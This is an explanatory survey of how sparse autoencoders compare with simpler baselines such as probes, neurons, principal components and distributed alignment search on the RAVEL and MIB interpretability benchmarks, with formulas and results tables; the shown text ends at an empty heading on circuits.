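# How newer interpretability methods compare with simple baselines in head-to-head benchmarks

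## The methods being compared and the baselines they face

Interpretability research on language models studies what happens inside a model as it turns input text into output text. Researchers read the model's internal numbers to tell, for example, whether it is handling French or a question about baseball. They also edit those numbers to change the output. Since 2023, much of the attention has gone to the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that breaks a model's internal state into many simpler components. Older tools that need far less compute can do many of the same jobs, and since 2024 several research groups have compared old and new tools on the same tasks.

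### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and its main activations are 4,096 numbers long.

Most of the methods work on the residual stream, a running vector that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a communication channel. Each layer reads from this vector through a linear map and adds its output back. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

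The simplest approach is to examine one coordinate of an activation vector at a time, without transforming the vector first. These comparisons often loosely call each coordinate a neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word for layers where the architecture gives the axes a special role. The residual stream has no such axes. Rotating it and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore little reason to expect a single residual-stream coordinate to mean anything, so raw neurons are a weak baseline there.

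Even where the axes are special, a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions.

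The 2022 toy models show how this can work. The researchers trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions and varied how rare the features were. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. These five features interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is about 0.31, so when one feature is on at strength 1, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives 0.31 instead of 0. If features rarely occur together, the network can filter out most of that noise, but each coordinate alone still responds to at least four of the five features.

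How far this carries over to large models is less certain, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged. Superposition is also probably not the only reason neurons mix concepts. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found neurons that mixed concepts.

### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions in activation space, and there are more concepts than coordinates, the natural approach is to search for those directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treated this as sparse dictionary learning, an old problem in which the goal is to find a set of directions such that adding a few of them together rebuilds any activation. Bricken and colleagues did the same that autumn on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions.

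The standard form has two steps, given here in the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*. The encoder takes an activation $x$ of length $n$ and produces a much longer list of $M$ numbers:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Each entry of the list is a latent. It takes a weighted sum of the activation, and the function $\sigma$ sets the result to zero unless it is large enough. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from whatever is left:

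$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to latent $i$. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is $\lambda$ times the number of nonzero latents. Neither term uses concepts or labels. Activating one more latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ therefore turns faithful descriptions with too many parts to read into short, readable ones that lose detail.

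The number of active latents is hard to optimise directly because each latent's contribution to the count jumps from 0 to 1, and the main designs handle this differently. The 2023 version penalised the total size of the latents instead of their number. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the K largest latents for each token. JumpReLU autoencoders, the kind in Gemma Scope, learn a separate cut-off for each latent.

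Papers in this field report L0, the average number of active latents per token, with nearly every result. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives figures for autoencoders that many researchers use. One for layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 38, and its reconstruction misses 23% of the variance in the activations. One for layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B has an L0 of 32 and misses 37%. A version with four times as many latents has an L0 of 35 and misses 32%. Any method that uses only the latents therefore lacks some of the information in the activations.

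A latent is initially identified only by a number. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which documents a set of autoencoders from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the usual way to name latents. Researchers collect the passages on which a latent is most active and ask a stronger language model for a short description of what they share. This scales to millions of latents, but the descriptions can be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that separated Italian places from others almost perfectly but had been automatically labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

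Training these networks takes a lot of compute, so most comparisons rely on public suites. Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in August 2024, covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B with more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting the versions at different sparsity levels. Producing it took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, October 2024) provides 256 autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, covering four positions in each of 32 layers, with dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. Newer suites exist, including Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) for the Gemma 3 models, but the best-known comparisons used the 2024 suites, so their results apply primarily to those autoencoders.

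### Why a baseline is necessary

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check an autoencoder's dictionary against one. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would measure whether an autoencoder was working, but reported that they had "yet to find anything satisfactory". One candidate, the total information in the autoencoder and its data, could rate dictionaries with hundreds of latents active at once above sparser ones. They instead relied on inspecting latents by eye, how often latents fired, reconstruction error, and toy models where they knew the answer. A year later, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the field still had no consensus on a reliable measure.

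The early papers mostly optimised proxy metrics, above all reconstruction error at a given L0. Low error shows that a set of directions can rebuild the activations, but not that the model itself computes with those directions. Other proxies also have problems, as the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests.

Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that an autoencoder that finds a model's concepts should help with some real task that is hard to fake. They concede that success at such a task is only a proxy for understanding, but consider it a better one than reconstruction error. Task scores also need to be compared with a baseline. If an autoencoder spots French text 95% of the time and a much simpler classifier does equally well, the score doesn't show any advantage to using the autoencoder.

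### The cheap alternatives

Most of the baselines score a new activation $x$ against a single direction $w$ by taking the dot product $w \cdot x$. They differ in how they choose $w$.

Difference-in-means needs a set of examples that contain the concept and a set that do not. It averages the activations in each set and subtracts:

$$w = \bar{x}_{positive} - \bar{x}_{negative}$$

That is the entire method.

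A linear probe uses the same labelled examples but fits the direction to them by logistic regression. It turns the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)})$, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ on a positive example and $-\log(1-p)$ on a negative one. Because the probe is fitted to whatever separates the two sets, it can rely on an accidental difference between them, such as examples in one set ending in full stops more often.

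Principal component analysis ignores the labels. It subtracts the average activation and takes the unit direction along which the remaining vectors vary most:

$$w = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \sum_i \big(w \cdot (x_i - \bar{x})\big)^2$$

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, to detect a concept. That variation may have nothing to do with the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues instead use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the activation's dimensions before fitting a logistic regression, so "PCA" refers to different methods in the two papers' results tables.

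With raw neurons, the score is a single coordinate, $x_j$, and the only choice is which coordinate to use. A simple rule is to take the one whose average differs most between positive and negative examples. The same rule can pick a latent from an autoencoder, so the two are easy to compare. In an early check of this sort, Bricken and colleagues took a latent they had found for Arabic script and looked for the neuron whose activity tracked it most closely. That neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic was only a small part of the mixture.

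Prompting works through a model's input text, without reading or changing its internals. To detect a concept, a researcher asks a language model whether a text contains it. Researchers can also get a model to write about a concept by putting an instruction before the request. For example, they might tell the model that it must always bring up baseball, then add "Write a poem."

Steering is the counterpart of that second use for methods that have a direction. The model runs as normal, except that at some layer each activation $x$ becomes $x + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. For an autoencoder, $w$ is the decoder direction $d_i$ of the chosen latent. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses a variant that clamps the latent to a fixed value $\alpha$, decodes, and adds back the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Since the decoder is linear,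 this gives $x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\,d_i$. The variant adds the same direction, but less of it on tokens where the latent was already active.

### Two ways of keeping score

Benchmarks usually report detection results as AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a method for detecting French gives two French sentences scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two English sentences scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than both English scores, while the 0.4 is higher than only the 0.1. The French sentence therefore scores higher in three of the four possible French-English pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Because only the order of the scores matters, AUROC can be used to compare a probe's probabilities with a latent's raw activations, even though they are in different units. For the same reason,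 a high AUROC does not provide a threshold for classifying real text.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) objects to probing because a probe can succeed on a representation that has no effect on the model's behaviour. The paper instead uses interchange interventions, which it illustrates with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that one location inside the network holds the sum of the first two. The network first runs on a base input, 1 + 2 + 3, and returns 6. It then runs on a source input, 4 + 5 + 6. Finally, it runs on the base input again, with that one location overwritten by its value from the source input. If the hypothesis is right, the location now holds 4 + 5 = 9, and the network returns 9 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean that the location does not matter to the answer, and 15 would mean that it was carrying the third number as well. The score is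 the share of such input pairs on which the output matches the prediction, which *PLOT* (2026) and other papers call interchange intervention accuracy.

A language model's activation vector usually encodes more than one concept, so researchers want to swap only the part that encodes the concept they are studying. To do this, they need a featurizer, which is any map from the activation to a new set of coordinates and back. The coordinates can be the latents of a sparse autoencoder, principal components, or the activation's original axes. Researchers can also learn which part to swap by training on the swaps themselves. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns which subspace to swap. Binary masking instead learns which coordinates to swap.

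### Supervised and unsupervised methods

A supervised method needs someone to name the concept in advance and supply labelled examples of it, while an unsupervised method finds its directions without either. Jørgensen and Hansen describe a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows. Someone still has to work out which of the many thousands of latents, if any, corresponds to a concept such as "French", and that step can use labelled examples too.

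| Method | Where the directions come from | What ties one of them to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, difference-in-means | Labelled examples | The same examples |
| Distributed alignment search, binary masking | Input pairs with a predicted output after the swap | The same pairs |
| Principal components | Variation in the activations | The choice of text to run it on, or labelled examples |
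| Raw neurons | The model's own axes | Labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | Unlabelled text | An automatic label, or labelled examples |
| Prompting | No direction | The concept's name |

The third column matters a lot in practice for autoencoders. A benchmark that relies on automatic labels tests the labels along with the latents, so a poor score could come from either. Using labelled examples to pick the latent mostly removes this problem, but the method is then no longer unsupervised, and a probe could be trained on the same examples.

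A test that starts with a named concept and plenty of labelled text favours supervised methods, because it supplies exactly what they need. It gives an autoencoder no credit for finding something nobody had thought to look for, which is the main reason to train one. But many real uses also start with a named concept, such as toxic text, and for those the simpler supervised method is a legitimate alternative. Wu and colleagues note that supervised methods need to know their concepts beforehand, but that a new concept can be added without retraining the rest. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary may be incomplete, and better labels for its features will not add a missing concept.

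## RAVEL: separating one attribute of an entity from the others

When a language model processes the word "Paris", a single activation can carry the city's country, continent, language and time zone. *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models), by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), tested whether interpretability methods can find the part of the activation that carries one of these facts and change it without disturbing the others. It compared methods including a sparse autoencoder, principal components, a probe, binary masking and distributed alignment search (DAS) on Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta. Three of the paper's five authors had introduced DAS a year earlier.

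### The data

RAVEL covers five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has four to six attributes, 23 in all. Cities have a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. Verbs have a definition, past tense, pronunciation and third-person singular.

Some prompts ask for an attribute, such as "Paris is in the continent of". Others, taken from Wikipedia, only mention the entity, such as "Tokyo is a large city". A method can't isolate knowledge that the model lacks, so Huang and colleagues kept the entities and prompts on which Llama2-7B did best. That left 2,800 entities, and the model answered 94% to 97% of the prompts correctly, depending on the type.

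The test has two versions. In one, the methods train on half of the entities and are tested on new ones. In the other, the entities stay the same but the prompt wordings are new.

### The Cause and Isolation scores

Suppose a method identifies part of the activation as encoding an entity's continent. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". An interchange intervention copies that part of the activation from the last token of "Tokyo" to the last token of "Paris". If that part does encode the continent, the model now answers "Asia" instead of "Europe".

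RAVEL then applies the same swap to a different prompt, "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French". If it becomes "Japanese", the swap has changed the language as well as the continent.

The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source entity's value. The Isolation score is the share of swaps that leave another attribute at its original value, averaged over all the other attributes. The final score, called Disentangle, is the mean of the two:

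$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

In an invented example, we swap the whole activation for 100 pairs of cities, with continent as the target. The continent changes correctly in 90 pairs, so Cause is 0.90. But the country stays the same in only 2 pairs, the language in 8, the time zone in 10, and latitude and longitude in none. Isolation is the average of 0.02, 0.08, 0.10, 0 and 0, which is 0.04.

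| Intervention (invented numbers) | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Change nothing | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Swap a good "continent" feature | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The middle row gives a baseline for the real results, since a method that does nothing earns about half marks. On Llama2-7B it would score roughly 48 out of 100, because the model gets about 5% of the prompts wrong even without interference. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) later trained a second network to choose where DAS should intervene in Llama3-8B. One version came close to doing nothing. It changed the target attribute only 12% of the time on average, left the others alone 98% of the time, and still scored 54.8.

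### How each method chooses what to swap

DAS looks for a set of directions in the activation and swaps only what lies along them. Write $x$ for the base activation, $x'$ for the source activation, and $W$ for a matrix whose $k$ rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. The new activation is

$$x_{new} = x + W^\top W\,(x' - x)$$

Training starts from random directions. At each step the model runs with $x_{new}$ in place, and the method adjusts $W$ to make the source entity's value, $A_{E'}$, a more likely answer:

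$$L_{Cause} = -\log p(A_{E'} \mid x_{new})$$

The model's own weights stay fixed. Huang and colleagues tried $k$ = 32, 128, 512 and 2,048, out of 4,096 dimensions.

A toy network in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* shows why the choice of directions matters. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs after a 20° rotation, and it answers "true" when the units add up to more than 1.8. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the answer to "true". But copying the first hidden unit from the source gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false", because each unit mixes both inputs. Undoing the rotation, copying the first coordinate from the source and rotating again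 gives a sum of 1.88, which changes the answer to "true".

Binary masking (DBM) has no rotation. Each of the original coordinates gets a number $m_i$, which a sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a switch between 0 (keep) and 1 (copy):

$$x_{new,i} = \big(1 - \sigma(m_i/T)\big)\,x_i + \sigma(m_i/T)\,x'_i$$

The temperature $T$ falls during training, so the switches end up almost fully on or off. The loss is $L_{Cause}$ plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$ that discourages copying too many coordinates. The approach goes back to work such as *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021), which looked for interventions on a small share of neurons, for example 1% to 5%.

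Neither loss includes any reason to leave the other attributes alone. A DAS subspace that changes the continent, the language and the time zone together has a perfectly good $L_{Cause}$. Huang and colleagues therefore added multi-task versions of both methods, MDAS and MDBM, which also train on prompts about the other attributes:

$$L = L_{Cause} + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{B \in \mathcal{O}} -\log p(B_E \mid x_{new})$$

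$\mathcal{O}$ is the set of other attributes, and $B_E$ is the base entity's value for attribute $B$. When the target attribute is the continent of Paris, the method now trains the model to answer "Asia" to the continent prompt and "French" to the language prompt. These two objectives correspond to the two halves of the Disentangle score.

The remaining methods never train on swaps. The adversarial probe learns a subspace to remove so that a linear classifier can no longer predict the attribute from what remains. RAVEL then swaps that subspace. For principal components and the sparse autoencoder, RAVEL trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the coordinates each method produces, with a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. It then swaps the coordinates whose weights exceed a threshold.

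### Results on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues tried every method at each layer and reported the best Disentangle score. The last two columns below are averages of the scores they list on unseen entities for the five entity types.

| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen contexts | Cause | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | – |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 25.8 |
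| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 | 29.2 | 67.9 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 | 38.3 | 59.4 |
| Binary masking on neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 | 43.3 | 61.0 |
| Multi-task binary masking | 53.7 | 53.9 | 46.8 | 60.7 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 47.7 | 65.2 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | 32.5 | 87.8 |

Multi-task DAS scores highest on both versions. The sparse autoencoder scores about the same as no intervention. It beats principal components by 8 or 9 points, roughly ties with the probe on unseen entities, and trails masked neurons by about 3 points.

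The autoencoder did have an effect, but it varied by attribute. For the language of unseen cities, swapping the chosen latents changed the answer only 5% of the time and left other attributes alone 92% of the time. For the country of the same cities, the swap changed the answer 70% of the time but preserved the other attributes only 40% of the time. The average of the two percentages is close to 50 in both cases.

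Multi-task DAS, the winning method, has weak spots too. On unseen cities it scored 73.4, against 52.8 for the autoencoder, and most of that lead came from Cause (57.1 against 23.7). On unseen verbs it scored only 49.5, less than plain DAS. It changed the past tense just 1.2% of the time, so nearly all of that score came from leaving other attributes unchanged.

### Which gaps the set-up could explain

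The autoencoder in this test was small, with 16,384 latents, and lightly trained. Its training data for each entity type came from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, whereas Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained autoencoders for a smaller model on 300 million to 1.5 billion tokens. But Huang and colleagues trained theirs on sentences about the right kind of entity, at the exact place where they would intervene, an advantage that public autoencoders don't have.

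Poor training would hurt results because the swapped activation lacks whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The model may then get the language of Paris wrong even if the swapped latents had nothing to do with language. Huang and colleagues mention this problem, which the other methods avoid because their changes of coordinates are lossless.

The way latents were chosen may also have lowered their score, since a classifier can pick latents that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Binary masking instead chooses coordinates by swapping them and checking how the output changes. Some attributes also give a classifier very little to learn from. A linear probe on layer 7 named the right country for 78% of unseen cities but the right past tense for 0% of unseen verbs, as expected when every verb has its own past tense. A weak autoencoder and this difference in selection could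 easily account for a 3-point deficit against neurons, so the 2024 results don't show whether latents are worse units than neurons.

These results are better evidence for comparing the autoencoder with principal components, since Huang and colleagues used the same kind of classifier for both methods. But the autoencoder's lead comes from its Isolation score. Its Cause score is much lower, 29 against 53 for principal components, so part of its advantage is that its interventions changed the model's output less.

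DAS and DBM had an obvious advantage because they were trained on the kind of swap that the benchmark scores, though the test entities or prompts were new, so this was not memorisation. The multi-task results give some idea of how large the advantage is. Adding the Isolation half of the score to the loss raised DAS by 3.6 points on unseen entities and 8.3 on unseen contexts, without changing the kind of feature it could find. Multi-task DAS beat the autoencoder by 11.5 and 18.8 points respectively, and at least part of that gap must come from training on what the benchmark scores.

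DAS beat binary masking by 4.3 points on unseen entities and 7.5 on unseen contexts. Training on swaps can't explain this gap, because both methods trained on the same kind of swap with nearly the same loss. The main difference is that DAS can use any direction, while masking has to use the existing coordinates. With the multi-task losses, the gap grows to 6.4 and 11.7 points. This is the most solid finding in the table, and one would expect it because the coordinates of the residual stream have no special role.

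Differences in compute don't explain much of the methods' results. The autoencoder, the newer unsupervised method, needed the least compute to train, taking about 100 seconds for a pass over 100,000 examples once the activations were on disk. DAS with 128 directions needed about 50 seconds per 1,000 examples because it has to run and backpropagate through Llama itself.

Each result comes from a single run, so small differences deserve little weight. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that one autoencoder design's RAVEL scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points across five random seeds. The autoencoder and the probe, which differ by 0.2 points on unseen entities, are therefore effectively tied.

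Later versions of the test removed the problem with the classifier. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for sparse autoencoders, trains a binary mask on the latents instead. Chanin measured about 70 this way for a public autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B. The model and prompts differ from those behind the earlier 48.6, so the difference between the scores can't be read as progress. When Chanin shuffled the autoencoder's decoder directions, the score fell to 29, much worse than with no intervention at all. The benchmark can therefore at least distinguish a working autoencoder from a broken one.

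### Public autoencoders against neurons in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger dealt with two of these objections in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (September 2024). They used four autoencoders that others had trained and released: one from OpenAI, one by Joseph Bloom and two from Apollo Research. They chose features the same way for each one, by training a binary mask on swaps. Neurons served as the baseline and DAS as an upper reference point.

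The task was much narrower than the original. Because GPT-2 small is a weak model, each prompt included five worked examples, and the task used only cities whose names are a single token and whose country and continent the model could correctly name. That left 40 cities and two attributes. The training and test swaps used the same cities to give the autoencoders their best chance.

| Features | Layer 1: country / continent | Layer 5: country / continent |
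|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 / 96 | 94 / 96 |
| Neurons | 71 / 72 | 73 / 72 |
| OpenAI autoencoder | 73 / 73 | 70 / 70 |
| Bloom autoencoder | 43 / 45 | 64 / 62 |
| Two Apollo autoencoders | 54–59 / 52–57 | 44 / 39–40 |

With better training and fairer selection, the OpenAI autoencoder matched the neurons, but the other three autoencoders did worse. DAS scored more than 20 points higher than all of them. GPT-2 small therefore has directions that separate the two facts, but the autoencoders' dictionaries didn't supply them in a usable form.

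Poor reconstruction was again part of the problem. Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 activation with each autoencoder's reconstruction of it, without swapping anything. GPT-2 still got 95% of the countries right with OpenAI's autoencoder, but only 56% with Bloom's and 1% with one of the Apollo autoencoders. The 1% is hard to reconcile with the swap results, in which the same autoencoder produced the right country 86% of the time at the same layer.

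The tie with neurons may also mean less than it seems. When the target was the country, the neuron mask at layer 1 copied 89% of the coordinates, and the country came out right 96% of the time and the continent 46%. When the target was the continent, the mask copied only 12% of the coordinates, and the country came out right 97% of the time and the continent 48%. If a little under half of the city pairs share a continent, copying every coordinate in the first case and none in the second would give about the same numbers. The OpenAI autoencoder's figures are much the same, so it is quite possible that neither method separated country from continent at all.

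### What a successful swap can prove

A high score shows that the chosen part of the activation can control the attribute, but not that the model normally uses that part. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a part the model doesn't normally use can still pass the test. Suppose one direction varies with the city's country but has no effect on the output, while a second direction would affect the output but hardly varies on ordinary text. A direction halfway between them can pass because the cities differ along the first direction, and swapping their values along the halfway direction also changes the activation along the second. The output then changes through a pathway that was inactive before the intervention.

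This worry applies most to DAS, which searches for any direction that makes swaps succeed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, its inventors (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argue that the critics' definition counts even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, and that the cases found in practice come from how the critics trained and evaluated DAS. RAVEL's held-out entities and Isolation score make a direction that works by chance less likely to score well, but they don't rule out a dormant route that works consistently.

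More flexible methods can score well without isolating the attribute. Sun and colleagues noticed that their second network had access to both the attribute it was supposed to change and the question in the prompt. It could have learned to intervene only when the two matched, and so scored well without finding a "continent" subspace. They hid the question from the network to prevent this. Plain DAS can't do this because it uses one fixed subspace for every prompt. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that non-linear maps can reach over 80% accuracy on interchange interventions even in models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Restricting the maps to linear ones, as DAS does, avoids this problem.

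A low score may mean that the method failed, or that the model itself doesn't keep the two attributes separate. All five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude, but they separated language from continent more easily. Nobody knows the highest possible score on Llama2-7B. Multi-task DAS's scores show only that it is at least 60 on unseen entities and 66 on unseen contexts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) later tested the same families of methods on a wider set of tasks and newer models.

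## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: finding known variables and circuits

MIB (Mueller et al., 2025) incorporated part of RAVEL and added more tasks, newer models and a second kind of test. Its variable track scores how well a method locates a known intermediate result in a model, such as whether an addition carries a one. Its circuit track scores how well a method finds the components and connections that a model needs for a task. The variable track applies the same supervised selection to neurons, principal components and sparse autoencoder latents, which removes the main confound in RAVEL.

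### Tasks, models and test data

Both tracks share four tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), one of the most studied tasks in the field, the model must complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with the name Anna. The multiple-choice task (MCQA) needs no outside knowledge. For example, the model might read that a box is brown, then have to pick its colour from four options labelled A to D. The arithmetic task consists of adding and subtracting numbers with up to two digits. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) has an easy and a hard set of school science questions, each with four choices. The variable track also includes RAVEL prompts about the country, continent and language of cities.

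The four language models are GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) explains that the benchmark concentrates on pairs of model and task where the model answers at least 75% of prompts correctly. A model that can't add, for example, is unlikely to have a variable for the carry that a method could find.

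Each prompt comes with counterfactual prompts, which supply the values for the swaps. Mueller and colleagues fixed these pairings in advance, so every method is tested on the same swaps and nobody can pick easier ones. They also kept one test set private. Researchers upload their circuits or featurizers, and the organisers run them on that set. For IOI, the private prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public training and test data.

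RAVEL has 100,000 training examples and addition has 34,400, but MCQA has only 110. MCQA's public and private test sets have 50 questions each.

### How the variable track scores a method

The variable track starts from a hypothesis about the steps a model takes. For two-digit addition, the hypothesis is that the model uses the method children learn at school: add the ones digits, carry a one if the total is 10 or more, then add the tens digits and the carry.

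For example, the base prompt could be 13 + 25, with the answer 38, and the counterfactual 17 + 26, with the answer 43. Only the counterfactual has a carry. If we compute the base sum by hand but insert the carry from the counterfactual, the ones digit is still 8 and the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the predicted answer is 48.

The test then makes the matching swap inside the language model, copying only the featurizer's coordinates that supposedly hold the carry. If the model answers 48, the swap counts as a success. An answer of 38 means that the swap didn't change the answer, and 43 means that it copied the whole answer rather than just the carry.

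In this track, faithfulness means interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the intervention produces the predicted output. This score covers both failures that RAVEL scored separately. A method that does nothing fails on every pair where the variable should change the answer.

MCQA has two variables, the position of the right choice and the letter the model will output. Using different letters in two prompts makes it possible to distinguish the variables' effects. Suppose the base prompt labels its choices A to D and the last one is right, while the counterfactual prompt labels them W to Z and the second one is right. Swapping in only the position from the counterfactual prompt should make the model answer B, the second letter in the base prompt. Swapping in the output letter should make it answer X.

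### Neurons, components and latents under the same mask

RAVEL selected neurons with a mask trained on swaps, but it selected principal components and latents with a classifier. MIB selects all three with a binary mask trained on swaps. DAS again learns its own directions, and the crudest baseline swaps the whole activation.

The scores below are from the list that Arad and colleagues give. Each is an average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

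| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Answer letter, Gemma-2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| RAVEL continent, Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
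| RAVEL continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Carry, Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

When latents and neurons are selected the same way, latents do no better overall than neurons, which are the model's own axes. The full list has latent scores for 12 combinations of variable and model. Averaged over layers, neurons score higher in all 12, by about 5 points on average. At the best layer, latents score higher in three of the 12, by one point each.

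This doesn't mean that individual neurons represent these variables. A mask can select hundreds of neurons, and a large enough group can encode a variable that no single neuron encodes. But masks could also select groups of latents, and a variable is supposed to require fewer latents than neurons.

Latents trail neurons by an average of about 3 points on RAVEL and about 9 points on MCQA, though the two are practically tied on RAVEL's continent variable for Gemma-2. The shortage of MCQA training data may be part of the reason for the larger deficit there, since an autoencoder has many more latents than the activation has coordinates, and 110 examples are not many for choosing which latents to swap. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because latents also trail neurons by 9 points on the carry variable for Llama, where training data is plentiful.

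Reconstruction error could also matter. Even a mask that selects every latent leaves out the part of the activation that the autoencoder misses, whereas a neuron mask can always swap the whole activation by selecting every neuron. For the answer position on Gemma-2, swapping the whole activation at the best layer works 77% of the time, compared with 65% for the selected latents. This gap probably means that part of what the model uses for this variable lies outside the dictionary or that the mask failed to find the right latents, but the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

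Latents score about 4 points higher than principal components when averaged over layers, but about 2 points lower at the best layer. Which method is better therefore depends on whether we need it to work across many layers or only at one.

A method can get a high best-layer score without isolating the variable. Copying the whole activation scores 100 for the answer letter on Gemma-2, presumably because the activation at some late layer contains little else that affects the next token. The average over layers is more demanding, but it includes layers where the model may not hold the variable at all. The MCQA test set has 50 questions, so each is worth 2 points and small gaps on that task mean very little.

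DAS has the highest average over layers in every row except the carry on Gemma-2, where all five averages lie between 29 and 33 and no method seems to have found the variable. Gemma-2 may add numbers without using a single carry variable, or it may store the carry somewhere the test didn't cover. On Llama, DAS reaches 54 for the carry, well above the whole-activation swap, but it still fails on nearly half the pairs. Missing the carry is hardly a fault in a method if the model has no such variable, and no independent evidence settles whether these models do.

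### Circuits and their two scores

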